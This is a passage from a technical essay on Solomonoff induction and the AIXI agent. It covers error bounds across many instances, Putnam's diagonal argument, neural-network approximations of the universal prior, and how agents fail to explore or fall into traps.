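Suppose 2^20 worlds share a 100-bit description and differ only in a 20-bit setting. Each then has a complexity of about 120 bits, and the 99% limit on steps with h of at least 0.01 rises only from 10,600 to about 12,000. But a world can be far more complex than it has to be. A single world that needs a million-bit program raises the limit to about 69 million, far more than a trillion instances in 100-bit worlds would.

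The last error also comes later when the instances are in different worlds. If N instances use the mixture of "all zeros", "alternating" and "fair coin" and all watch fair coins, they are probably all exactly right after a few more than log2 N tosses. If the predictor is instead M, with one instance in each deterministic world that has a program of at most k bits, there are at most 2^k instances. One of these worlds contains the source that switches from zeros to ones after B(k − c) steps. The time until every instance has stopped making large errors therefore grows at least as fast as the busy beaver function of log2 N, up to a constant shift.

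### The cost of finding oneself

Instances can also be in the same world and see different parts of it. A program that predicts what one observer sees then has to specify both the laws of the world and where the observer is. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) adds the lengths of these two parts. It estimates that locating the observer takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 to pick out one of 7 billion people.

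These 111 bits would raise the bound on the expected sum of h by about 77. Even in a vast universe, locating the observer takes far fewer bits than describing the world itself. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits.

Theories in which everything happens somewhere are penalized more heavily. For example, a very short program can print the numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in binary, one after another, and the resulting endless string contains every finite string. But to predict an observer's data, one must also specify where they occur in the string, which generally takes about as many bits as writing them out, so such a theory doesn't improve M's predictions.

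Some people's locations have shorter descriptions than others. In a numbered list of people, number 1 and number 2^30 can be described much more briefly than most numbers in the billions. If several people have the same data so far, M therefore gives more weight to being the one with the simple number. It is hard to see why a simple number should make someone more likely to be that person, and this weighting affects predictions whenever the future depends on which of them one is.

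### Copies that share their data

The union bound doesn't require the instances to be independent, so the limits in the table also hold for correlated copies, but correlation changes how the failures cluster. When 2^20 instances each watch a separate fair coin, on average one of them sees 20 heads in 20 flips. If they all watch the same coin, the average is still one, but there is about a one in a million chance that all 2^20 are misled together. With 1,024 coins and 1,024 instances watching each, the chance of at least one misled group is about 1 in 1,000. Each copy's risk is the same in all three arrangements, but copies that watch the same coin can't usefully check each other.

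Copies that see different data can do much better by pooling it. For example, a million streams from the same 100-bit source can be interleaved into one long stream, with a single M predicting every bit in turn. The original program plus instructions for interleaving is enough to specify the long stream's source. If the instructions take 20 bits, the expected number of steps with h of at least 0.01 is at most about 8,300 across all million streams, compared with 6,900 for each stream without pooling. The common source doesn't have to be built into M, because the mixture already includes the hypothesis that the streams share one.

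Pooling can help even when the sources differ. If each of a million streams has its own 20-bit setting on top of the shared 100 bits, the pooled stream has a complexity of about 20 million bits, or 20 per stream, compared with 120 for each stream taken separately.

Combining the conclusions of separate instances, without their data, takes more care. Statisticians use e-values for this, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, as M(x)/μ(x) does at any fixed step. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) notes that the product of independent e-values is again an e-value. If the data overlap, multiplying them can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose two copies watch the same coin land on heads ten times in a row. Each has evidence of 1,024 to 1 for "always heads" over a fair coin, and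 the product is about a million to 1, but a fair coin would land on heads in all ten flips with probability 1 in 1,024.

*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) points out that the average of e-values is valid however they depend on each other, and shows that their product is also valid under some kinds of negative dependence. *E-values* (2019) proves that averaging is essentially the best method that treats all the e-values alike and works under every dependence. By Markov's inequality, the average evidence against the truth reaches R at a given step with probability at most 1/R, the same bound as for one instance.

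Averaging evidence across a group protects it from one unlucky member, but it also hides a member whose coin really is different. Suppose that after 20 tosses, one instance in 2^20 has seen only heads. Its evidence for "always heads" is 2^20 to 1, and every other instance's is zero, so the average is 1, which is no evidence either way. The average would be the same if that one coin had two heads.

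### Can an instance tell that it is unlucky?

An instance that knows it is one of a million might reason that somebody was likely to see 20 heads, so it shouldn't treat having seen them as strong evidence. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom, 2002) examines the same reasoning in cosmology. In a large and random enough universe, every possible observation is made by someone, if only by a brain that forms by chance with the right false impressions. Someone is then equally likely to measure a given temperature for the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, whatever its true temperature is. If the only evidence were that someone had made that measurement, astronomy could never distinguish between theories of such a universe.

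Bostrom replies that an observer also knows that *this* observer made the measurement. To turn that into a probability, he proposes the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. Nearly all careful observers measure 2.7 kelvin if that is the true temperature, but only a tiny fraction do if it is 3.1, so a measurement of 2.7 is strong evidence against 3.1 after all.

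For the coins, the assumption gives the same answer as ordinary updating. However many instances there are, a random one sees 20 heads with probability 2^−20 if all the coins are fair, and with probability 1 if they all have two heads. The unlucky instance should therefore keep its odds of 32,768 to 1 for "always heads", even though that hypothesis is false.

How many instances such odds mislead depends on how common two-headed coins are. Suppose the weights match the actual frequencies, so that one coin in 33 has two heads. Of 2^20 instances, about 31,800 watch two-headed coins, and all of them see 20 heads. On average, about one instance with a fair coin does too. Among the instances with this history, the odds of 32,768 to 1 are exactly right. If every coin is fair, those odds mislead every instance with this history. The history is the same in both populations, so an instance can't tell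 from its own data which population it is in.

A theorem of Ville's shows that the difficulty is general. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the theorem: for any set of streams with a probability below ε, some strategy of fair bets against the true source multiplies the gambler's money by more than 1/ε on every stream in the set. Every improbable kind of bad luck therefore looks like strong evidence against the truth to some gambler. A predictor that ignored all such evidence could never correct a mistaken belief.

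Data from the other instances can help by showing how common two-headed coins are. If an instance learns that only about one coin in 2^20 has two heads, it should expect a group of 2^20 instances to contain, on average, about one two-headed coin and one fair coin that has started with 20 heads. After seeing 20 heads, it should therefore give about even odds that its own coin is two-headed. The number of other instances does not itself affect these odds.

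Bostrom assumes a finite number of observers and leaves open how to choose the reference class. With infinitely many coins, "the fraction of instances that are misled" is undefined without an order or a weighting. At any step there are infinitely many misled instances and infinitely many others, so listing them alternately makes half appear misled. To apply the Self-Sampling Assumption here, one must supply a measure separately, as one must for the Everett interpretation.

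An instance on its own can still wait for more data. Each further toss corrects, on average, half of the fair-coin instances that have seen only heads, by showing them a tail. Instances with two-headed coins never see one. After 20 more tosses, there is only about a one in a million chance that any of the original 2^20 fair-coin instances is still misled. If one is, it gives odds of about 34 billion to 1 for "always heads".

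## What happens when the inductor can only be approximated?

An unlucky instance of M recovers once enough new data arrive. But nobody can run M, and for every predictor that people can run, there is a computable source on which it stays wrong forever, even though M would learn to predict that source almost perfectly.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, as an objection to Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far. If it gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, the next bit is a 1, and otherwise it is a 0. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

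These instructions are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable. A program that can only approximate the predictor's probabilities may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly 1/2, but it can always choose a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 0.51. The true probability of each bit is 1, so the predictor is off by at least 0.49 at every step.

A predictor's diagonal sequence always continues with the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or with 0 if the two are tied. For a predictor that always gives 1/2, this sequence is all zeros. Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, so its diagonal sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. Mixing Laplace's rule with a predictor for alternating bits would fix that failure, but the mixture is also computable and has its own diagonal sequence. A program that kept adding such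 fixes would still be a computable predictor, so it would have a diagonal sequence too.

The program for the diagonal sequence is a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor's program, so M's total log loss on the sequence is at most about the length of the predictor's program plus a constant. The predictor's loss, however, grows by about a bit at every step.

M's weights for strings can be approximated from below, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that its predictions, which are ratios of those weights, can't be. Suppose a program could produce estimates that rise toward M's probability that the next bit is 1. Let a second program output ones until one of these estimates passes 1/2, then output a 0, and repeat. An estimate always passes 1/2 eventually, because the string so far followed by endless ones is a computable sequence, which M learns to predict. The whole sequence is therefore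 computable, yet M gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 every time a 0 comes, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on M's prediction, but they may go up and down on the way, and we can't tell how close they are. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the program at some point. As Sterkenburg points out, if a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

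### A dilemma for defenders

Critics object that M depends on the choice of universal computer. Defenders reply that any two versions of M merge almost surely, since each dominates the other. Critics also object that M isn't computable, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders can't give both replies, because computable approximations need not merge with each other.

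Suppose one predictor treats the data as fair coin tosses, and another puts half its weight on the fair coin and half on endless zeros. After ten zeros, the second gives a probability of 1024/1025 to a 1 never appearing. The first gives this zero probability, however many more zeros follow. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this example. If one prior gives a positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement after seeing the same data. In the example, the second predictor gives such disagreement a probability of 1/2.

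A fair coin is a crude approximation of M, but it's hard to exclude on principle. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, you can design a universal computer on which that predictor counts as a finite approximation of M.

The agent's actions depend on the numbers it has calculated, so it wouldn't help a defender much to say that the agent's real beliefs are M's and the approximations are only tools for calculation. Neth also doubts that a physical agent can hold beliefs that nothing physical could compute.

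Solomonoff called his prior, M, a "gold standard" for real methods to approach. Sterkenburg finds this advice nearly empty, because M is the standard on the grounds that it converges for every computable source, and every approximation loses that property. That leaves only the advice to consider many hypotheses, and he thinks it more useful to ask which biases a given method has.

A more promising reply gives up some universality. It sets a limit on computing time and mixes all the sources that a program can compute within that limit. This mixture is computable and dominates every source on its list, so the bounds that depend on dominance hold for all of them, and any two mixtures of the same list merge. Neth objects that agreeing on such a list rules out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. He is right, but this loss seems acceptable to anyone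 who just wants a working predictor. Every sequence that the mixture fails to learn, including its own diagonal sequence, takes more computing time than the limit allows.

His argument also does not affect people who think a prior should express personal assumptions, as he says, because they never expected a universal prior.

### Training a network to imitate M

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate M with neural networks. They ran random programs on a universal computer and trained the networks to predict each next symbol of the outputs with as little log loss as possible.

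The method relies on the fact that no predictor has a lower average log loss than a mixture ξ of sources on sequences drawn from ξ. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore make the same predictions as ξ, which here is a version of M. To do this, it would have to infer from the data so far which sources are still plausible, as a Bayesian would, even though its weights are fixed after training.

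Real programs have to stop, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They proved that the frequencies in the training data approach M's probabilities as the limits and the number of samples grow. A network trained on this data would also approach M if it could represent M and training reached the right weights. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

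In the experiments, larger networks predicted better. For one family of sources, the ideal Bayesian mixture can be computed exactly, and the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched it. The networks can't be compared with M in this way, but all of them had losses below a loose upper limit on M's loss.

The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, while the LSTM, an older type of network, did better. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes the failure to how the Transformers encoded a symbol's position. If so, a different encoding may fix it, but success at 1,024 symbols still wouldn't guarantee success on endless data.

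Each network trained on 64 million sequences. A source that makes up 2^−30 of the training mix, or about one sequence in a billion, has only a 6% chance of appearing even once. The network might still predict it well by generalising from other sources, but the training loss would hardly change if it didn't.

### How a small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng worked out how much damage this can do. They consider a predictor ρ whose average log loss on sequences from the mixture ξ is at most η bits above ξ's own, added up over the whole stream. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from ξ. For a source with weight w in the mixture, they prove that ρ's expected total squared error is at most

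1.097 · (log2(1/w) + η/w).

(They add the squared gaps for both symbols, which doubles the totals.)

Suppose the source's weight is 2^−30. The exact mixture has η = 0, which gives a limit of about 33. If η is 0.001, the limit rises to about 1.18 million. On a deterministic source, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 adds 0.5 to the total at each step. The limit therefore allows about 66 steps of pure guessing when η is 0 and about 2.4 million when η is 0.001.

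The term η/w appears because only a share w of the mixture's sequences come from this source. If those sequences account for the whole average excess of η, their own average excess is η/w. It can be slightly larger if better predictions on other sequences offset some of it, but only slightly, because ρ's probabilities also have to add up to 1.

To show that the term is unavoidable, Li and Teng construct a bad approximation. They start with a source that emits one fixed sequence, and a beginning y of that sequence to which ξ gives a small probability q. Their approximation ρ copies all of ξ's predictions except the N that follow y along this sequence, where ρ gives 1/2. Changing one binary prediction to 1/2 adds at most one bit of log loss, and a sequence from ξ reaches each changed prediction with probability at most q. The average increase is therefore at most qN bits, so N can be as large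 as η/q. But the chosen source's sequence reaches every changed prediction, and each adds 0.5 to ρ's total error.

If no other source in the mixture begins with y, q equals w. With a weight of 2^−30 and an η of 0.001, ρ then guesses for 1,073,741 steps in a row, and its total error is about 537,000.

| Weight of the source | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit if η is 0.001 | Extra error in the construction |
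|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 11 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 2^−20 | 22 | 1,170 | 524 |
| 2^−30 | 33 | 1.18 million | 537,000 |
| 2^−40 | 44 | 1.2 billion | 550 million |

The universal mixture contains infinitely many sources for which q is within a constant factor of w. Each source used in the proof emits a string with no short description, then zeros forever. The approximation could predict the zeros perfectly after almost any other string and still do no better than guessing for a million steps after this one.

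These failures don't depend on unlucky data. Suppose there are N deterministic sources of equal weight, with one instance in each. The exact mixture's limit for the worst-predicted instance grows with log N, but an approximation's can grow in proportion to N. With 2^20 sources and an η of 0.001, the limits are 22 for the exact mixture and 1,170 for the approximation. Few instances can be predicted this badly at once, because they all share the same η.

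The bound and Putnam's argument together also show that no computable predictor has a finite η relative to the universal mixture over an endless stream. A finite η would make the predictor's total error finite on every computable source, but its total error on its own diagonal sequence is infinite. The same reasoning for finite streams implies that η must eventually grow by at least about 0.63w bits per step, where w is the diagonal sequence's weight. If the predictor's program is a million bits long, w is around 2^−1,000,000, so this growth is far too small to notice. Putnam's argument therefore proves that every real predictor fails on some sequence, but it gives no reason to expect a large average error over any realistic length of time.

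### Average errors and a changed mix of sources

The approximation adds almost no error on average when each source is weighted as it is in the mixture. Li and Teng prove that ρ's average squared error exceeds ξ's by at most about 0.69η. In the example where the source has weight 2^−30, an extra error of 537,000 on that source adds only 0.0005 to the average.

At each step, ξ's prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. The proof uses the standard fact that the mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any given number is their variance plus the squared distance from their average to that number. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore adds exactly the squared gap between ξ and ρ. The squared Hellinger distance doesn't split up this way, and its average can rise by an amount of order √η, which is much larger when η is small.

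Someone may use a predictor on a different mix of sources from the one in training. Suppose the new mix gives no source more than C times its training weight. Compared with an exact mixture built for the new mix, ρ's average extra error is then at most

0.69 · (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))².

If η is 0.001 and the tests cover only a family of sources that made up 1% of the training mix, C is 100 and the limit is about 5.8. If the family made up a millionth of the mix, the limit is about 900, compared with 14 for the exact mixture. For a single source with a weight of 2^−30, it is about 750,000, below the earlier limit of 1.18 million. The limit depends on the weight of the whole family, so a rare source in a common family has some protection on average, though it may still be the one in the family that is predicted badly.

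This suggests training more on rare but important families. If the millionth becomes 1% of the training mix, its limit falls from 900 to 5.8, provided training reaches the same η on the new mix. The formula also supports including some of the original data when fine-tuning a model on a new task, because this limits how much worse its predictions on the old tasks can get.

Changing the universal computer is another way to change the mixture. If translating between two computers takes c bits, the added error is of order c for the exact mixture, but can be of order c + 4^c · η for an approximation. With η at 0.001, the second term is about 1,000 for a 10-bit translator and about a billion for a 20-bit one. So the choice of computer, which Neth showed can matter forever, can also add a lot of error over a finite time.

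Another remedy is to change what training minimises. Li and Teng show that if training minimises the average squared log loss of whole sequences, the error on a single source depends on √(η/w) instead of η/w, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. This would reduce a million to about a thousand, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because η then measures an excess in squared loss. If the training data have category labels, training can also minimise the excess loss of the worst category directly.

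### Learning from finite data

So far η has stood for every way ρ falls short of ξ. Li and Teng split it into three parts: the network may be unable to represent ξ, training may not find the best weights, and the training data are finite. They prove that, for any fixed margin, the probability that η exceeds the first two parts by more than that margin shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows.

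The average of η over all possible training sets can still be infinite. Suppose the data are single fair coin tosses, and the learner must choose between "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". If all m training tosses are 0, which has probability 2^−m, it chooses "always 0". A later 1 then gives it infinite log loss, and any positive chance of an infinite loss makes the average infinite. With squared error, the average over training sets has a finite upper bound, and the part of that bound due to finite data shrinks exponentially.

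Both results are weak in practice, because the exponent in the proof contains the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every string of 256 bits is possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^−256, and the guarantee is uninformative until there are around 2^512 training sequences. Networks probably learn much faster than that, but this proof doesn't show it. The proof also covers only test sequences of the same length as those in training, and Li and Teng leave longer ones as an open problem. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained network eventually becomes correct, however much data it trained on.

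### How much of this applies to language models?

Language models also train by minimising log loss on a huge mixture of sources, and Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt could be seen as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction. Li and Teng think their results help explain why such models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but can do badly on rare tasks.

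That explanation is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it. They show that a predictor with a small η can fail badly on a rare source, but the proof constructs a predictor specifically to fail this way. A trained network might instead spread its errors fairly evenly, or handle rare sources well because they resemble common ones.

Nobody knows η for a real language model either, since that would require knowing the exact mixture behind its training text. A total of 0.001 bits is a demanding standard, because a model that loses 0.001 bits more than the ideal on every token (a word or part of one) reaches it after a single token, and reaches 100 bits after 100,000 tokens. The weight w is now the source's share of the training text, which may be unrelated to how simple the source is, since a very simple rule can be rare in what people write.

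There is also direct evidence that language models depart from Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian's current probability for an event equals the average probability it expects to assign after the next observation. Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of this on leading models and found systematic violations, according to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026). The review replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained model. That is a fair defence, but it means we can't predict how a real model will behave from the theory alone. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) likewise cautions that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't automatically extend to Transformers.

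Some experiments are consistent with the idea that approximation increases errors most on rare sources, but they have other explanations too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports a finding by Wan and Mei that Transformers improve more when fine-tuned on examples they had predicted badly than on ones they had predicted well. Almost any learner would show this pattern, because badly predicted examples leave more room to improve. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their networks did worse on the outputs of longer programs, which are rarer in training, but M's own errors also grow with program length. The limit on M's errors grows in proportion to the length, while an approximation's limit can double with each extra bit. Measuring how fast the errors grow would require comparing them across sources whose weights in the training distribution are known, which is possible for networks trained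 on random programs but much harder for models trained on text.

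## What follows for an agent that acts on its predictions?

The predictor discussed so far only receives data, so its errors increase its log loss but don't change what it receives next. An agent that chooses actions based on its predictions also determines which data it sees, and one bad choice can leave it with no good ones.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced the standard model of such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, each step's reward has 99% of the weight of the one before. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,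 scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

AIXI predicts with a universal mixture ξ like M, except that its candidates are environments, which take the agent's actions as input. At each step, AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest value under ξ, given the history. The policies it compares include some that spend steps gathering information, so AIXI explores when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the reward lost by exploring.

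Nobody can run AIXI either. Leike proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that always settles on the right one eventually. For any fixed margin, though, a program can do this for an agent whose value is within that margin of AIXI's.

### Beliefs about actions that the agent never takes

Running any policy in the true environment μ generates a stream of data. Dominance holds for this stream too, so Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem applies. Leike concludes that the value the agent expects from its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1, which is called on-policy convergence.

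The guarantee of eventual correctness covers only the histories that the agent's policy produces. If the agent never takes some action, it gets no data about that action's effects, so a false belief about those effects can last forever.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2. Action B gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward of 1, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to B already giving a reward of 1, and trying B once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875.

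Now suppose that the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, so the probability that B never pays rises to 102/103. The value of any plan that includes another try is then, at the time of the try, at most

102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455,

where 0.45 is the value of getting nothing for one step and 1/2 at every later step. Taking A forever is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries B again. The same calculation works for a failed try at any step from 9 onwards. If B starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of time, while its predictions about A stay perfect.

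Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would avoid this kind of failure, at least on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards based on the gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does.

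Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets even the weak standard. According to Lattimore and Hutter, his key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. After that, we can change the environment so that some sequence of actions the agent no longer tries would lead to the highest reward. The agent's data stay the same, so it acts as before and keeps falling short of that reward. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), a later paper of Orseau's, points out the underlying difference, which is that AIXI is not passive like a sequence predictor.

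### A prior that keeps the agent on one policy

Orseau's result holds for every prior, but some priors have much worse effects. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for almost any computable policy, however bad, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it.

Start with any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and that gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Then define a new mixture,

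ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ.

The mixture is universal because it contains ξ, and the weights of a universal mixture may add up to less than 1. While the agent follows π, ν gives each observation the same probability as ξ does, so no data can shift weight between them. If the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

If the agent continues with π, its expected value is that of π under ξ. If it deviates, ν contributes nothing, and ξ contributes at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So the agent follows π for as long as π's expected value under ξ is more than ε. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the task is to predict bits, and π gets only every third bit right. An agent with the dogmatic prior for π would still follow it, although it could get half of the bits right by tossing a coin.

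The threat is false, but the agent could discover this only by deviating, and its predictions about what it does observe converge as usual. The change of prior would barely affect a predictor. With ε at 0.01, ξ′ gives every string at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss over an endless stream is at most about 7.6 bits higher. The agent in the example, however, loses two-thirds of the available reward at every step.

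Leike and Hutter agree that the universal computer behind such a prior is unnatural. Requiring the computer to have a short description on some ordinary reference machine would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, since the description has to include the policy. It would not exclude dogmas about very short policies such as "do nothing". The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use, and the one serious attempt they cite to find a natural machine failed.

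AIXI does meet an older standard, Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads both to a point where they choose differently, then rewards the first policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing.

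### Heaven and hell

A better prior can't solve every problem of this kind. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments and says that no agent can learn both. In one, going left at the first step leads to "heaven", the highest reward at every later step, and going right leads to "hell", the lowest. The other environment swaps left and right.

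Suppose an agent goes left with probability p. Compared with the best policy for each environment, it expects to lose a share 1 − p of the possible reward in the environment where going left is best, and a share p in the other. The two losses add to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. More patience or computing power would not help, because the agent must choose before it receives any data.

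A predictor that gave the two environments equal weight and watched someone else make this choice would lose one bit and then predict perfectly. The agent learns which environment it is in just as quickly, but by then it can't use the information.

Running many copies doesn't help much. If a million copies all go left, one of the two environments sends them all to hell. If each copy tosses a coin to choose, about half of them go to hell in either environment.

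Asymptotic optimality does not account for this loss. Once an agent is in hell, every action is equally good, so the gap between its value and the best available value is zero. Lattimore and Hutter mention this weakness and think it is unavoidable if environments can contain traps.

### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality is also too demanding, for a related reason. Cohen and colleagues prove that if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

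To see why, suppose that the agent would carry out some plan only five times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent carries out the plan a sixth time, and then gives the highest reward forever. The agent would see the same data in both environments, so it would never make the sixth attempt, and in the second environment it would forever get less reward than it could. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent already getting that would have no reason to try anything else.

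If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this bound is 37% after 10,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove the same about opportunities that make up a positive share of all steps.

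Some agents do meet these standards, and all of them get there by exploring more than AIXI does.

| Agent | When it explores | What shrinks to zero in computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | when it expects the information to pay for itself | nothing guaranteed |
| BayesExp | in bursts, when it expects to learn enough | the average gap, if its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast |
| Thompson sampling | when it acts on an environment drawn at random | the expected gap |
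| Inq | at random, more often when there is more to learn | the gap itself, if its planning horizon has a fixed limit |

Inq comes from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which notes that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter had earlier proved that no deterministic policy can be. In their proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. If doing so unlocked a reward of 1 only after that point, the agent would miss it.

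The agent can get around this by choosing its actions at random. Suppose that ten "downs" in a row unlock the reward, and the agent plays "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/10). This probability shrinks to zero, and the expected loss shrinks with it. But a run of ten starting at step t has a probability of about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so such runs keep occurring forever.

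Given the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, giving up asymptotic optimality seems better than accepting destruction. They say it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. But the safety of an agent that refuses to explore depends on its prior. An agent that avoids a real trap can have exactly the same data as one whose dogmatic prior makes it avoid a trap that doesn't exist, and neither can check its belief without taking the risk.

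### When mistakes can be undone

Thompson sampling is the simplest of the agents that explore enough. It draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward, and then draws again. The probability it assigns to the true environment never shrinks to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment and learns what the best policy does.

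In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero if the true environment is among the candidates. They give no rate of convergence and think one is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. The agent can also keep making large errors forever, as long as they become rare.

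Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. In the heaven-and-hell pair, regret can grow in proportion to time, so guaranteeing slower growth requires an assumption about the environment. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy throughout, while another follows the worst policy up to step t and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards goes to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, and with a suitable discount function, the regret of Thompson sampling divided by the number of steps goes to zero.

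The assumption is strong when the discount factor is constant, because the agent then always looks equally far ahead and the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. The assumption is easier to satisfy if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. It then holds for every finite-state environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Even when no action is fatal, this kind of exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.99, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first machine and earns 10 less than it would by always playing the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and so earns about 500 less.

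The problem is worse when the environment contains traps. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that a button leads to heaven, and the rest to the hypothesis that it leads to hell. AIXI would leave the button alone if its present reward was reasonable. An agent using Thompson sampling presses the button the first time it draws the heaven hypothesis. Until then it gets no data about the button, so its belief doesn't change, and it has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 10,000 draws. Leike and colleagues warn that any asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, in case any of them leads to a high reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure to explore, but the remedy suits only agents that can recover from their mistakes.

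### A million agents

If each of a million agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error, an average of 100 will make one. If the errors are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 60 and 140, and the chance that there are none is less than 1 in 10^43. Agents that all follow the same policy on the same data would instead either all make the error or all avoid it.

If each of N agents has at most a δ/N chance of making a fatal error, the chance that at least one of them makes one is at most δ, by the union bound. If each agent faces ten decisions that could be fatal, a limit of δ/(10N) per decision is enough for the same guarantee.

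This determines how much evidence an agent needs before it does something irreversible. Suppose it acts only once the data favour "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of R. If the act is in fact unsafe, the data ever reach this level with probability at most 1/R, by Ville's inequality. The risk for the whole population is therefore at most δ if

R = N/δ, or log2 N + log2(1/δ) in bits.

With a δ of 1%, these are the earlier limits on misleading evidence, 6.6 bits for one agent and 26.6 bits for a million agents. If an act could be unsafe in several ways, the data must favour "safe" over each of them by a factor of R.

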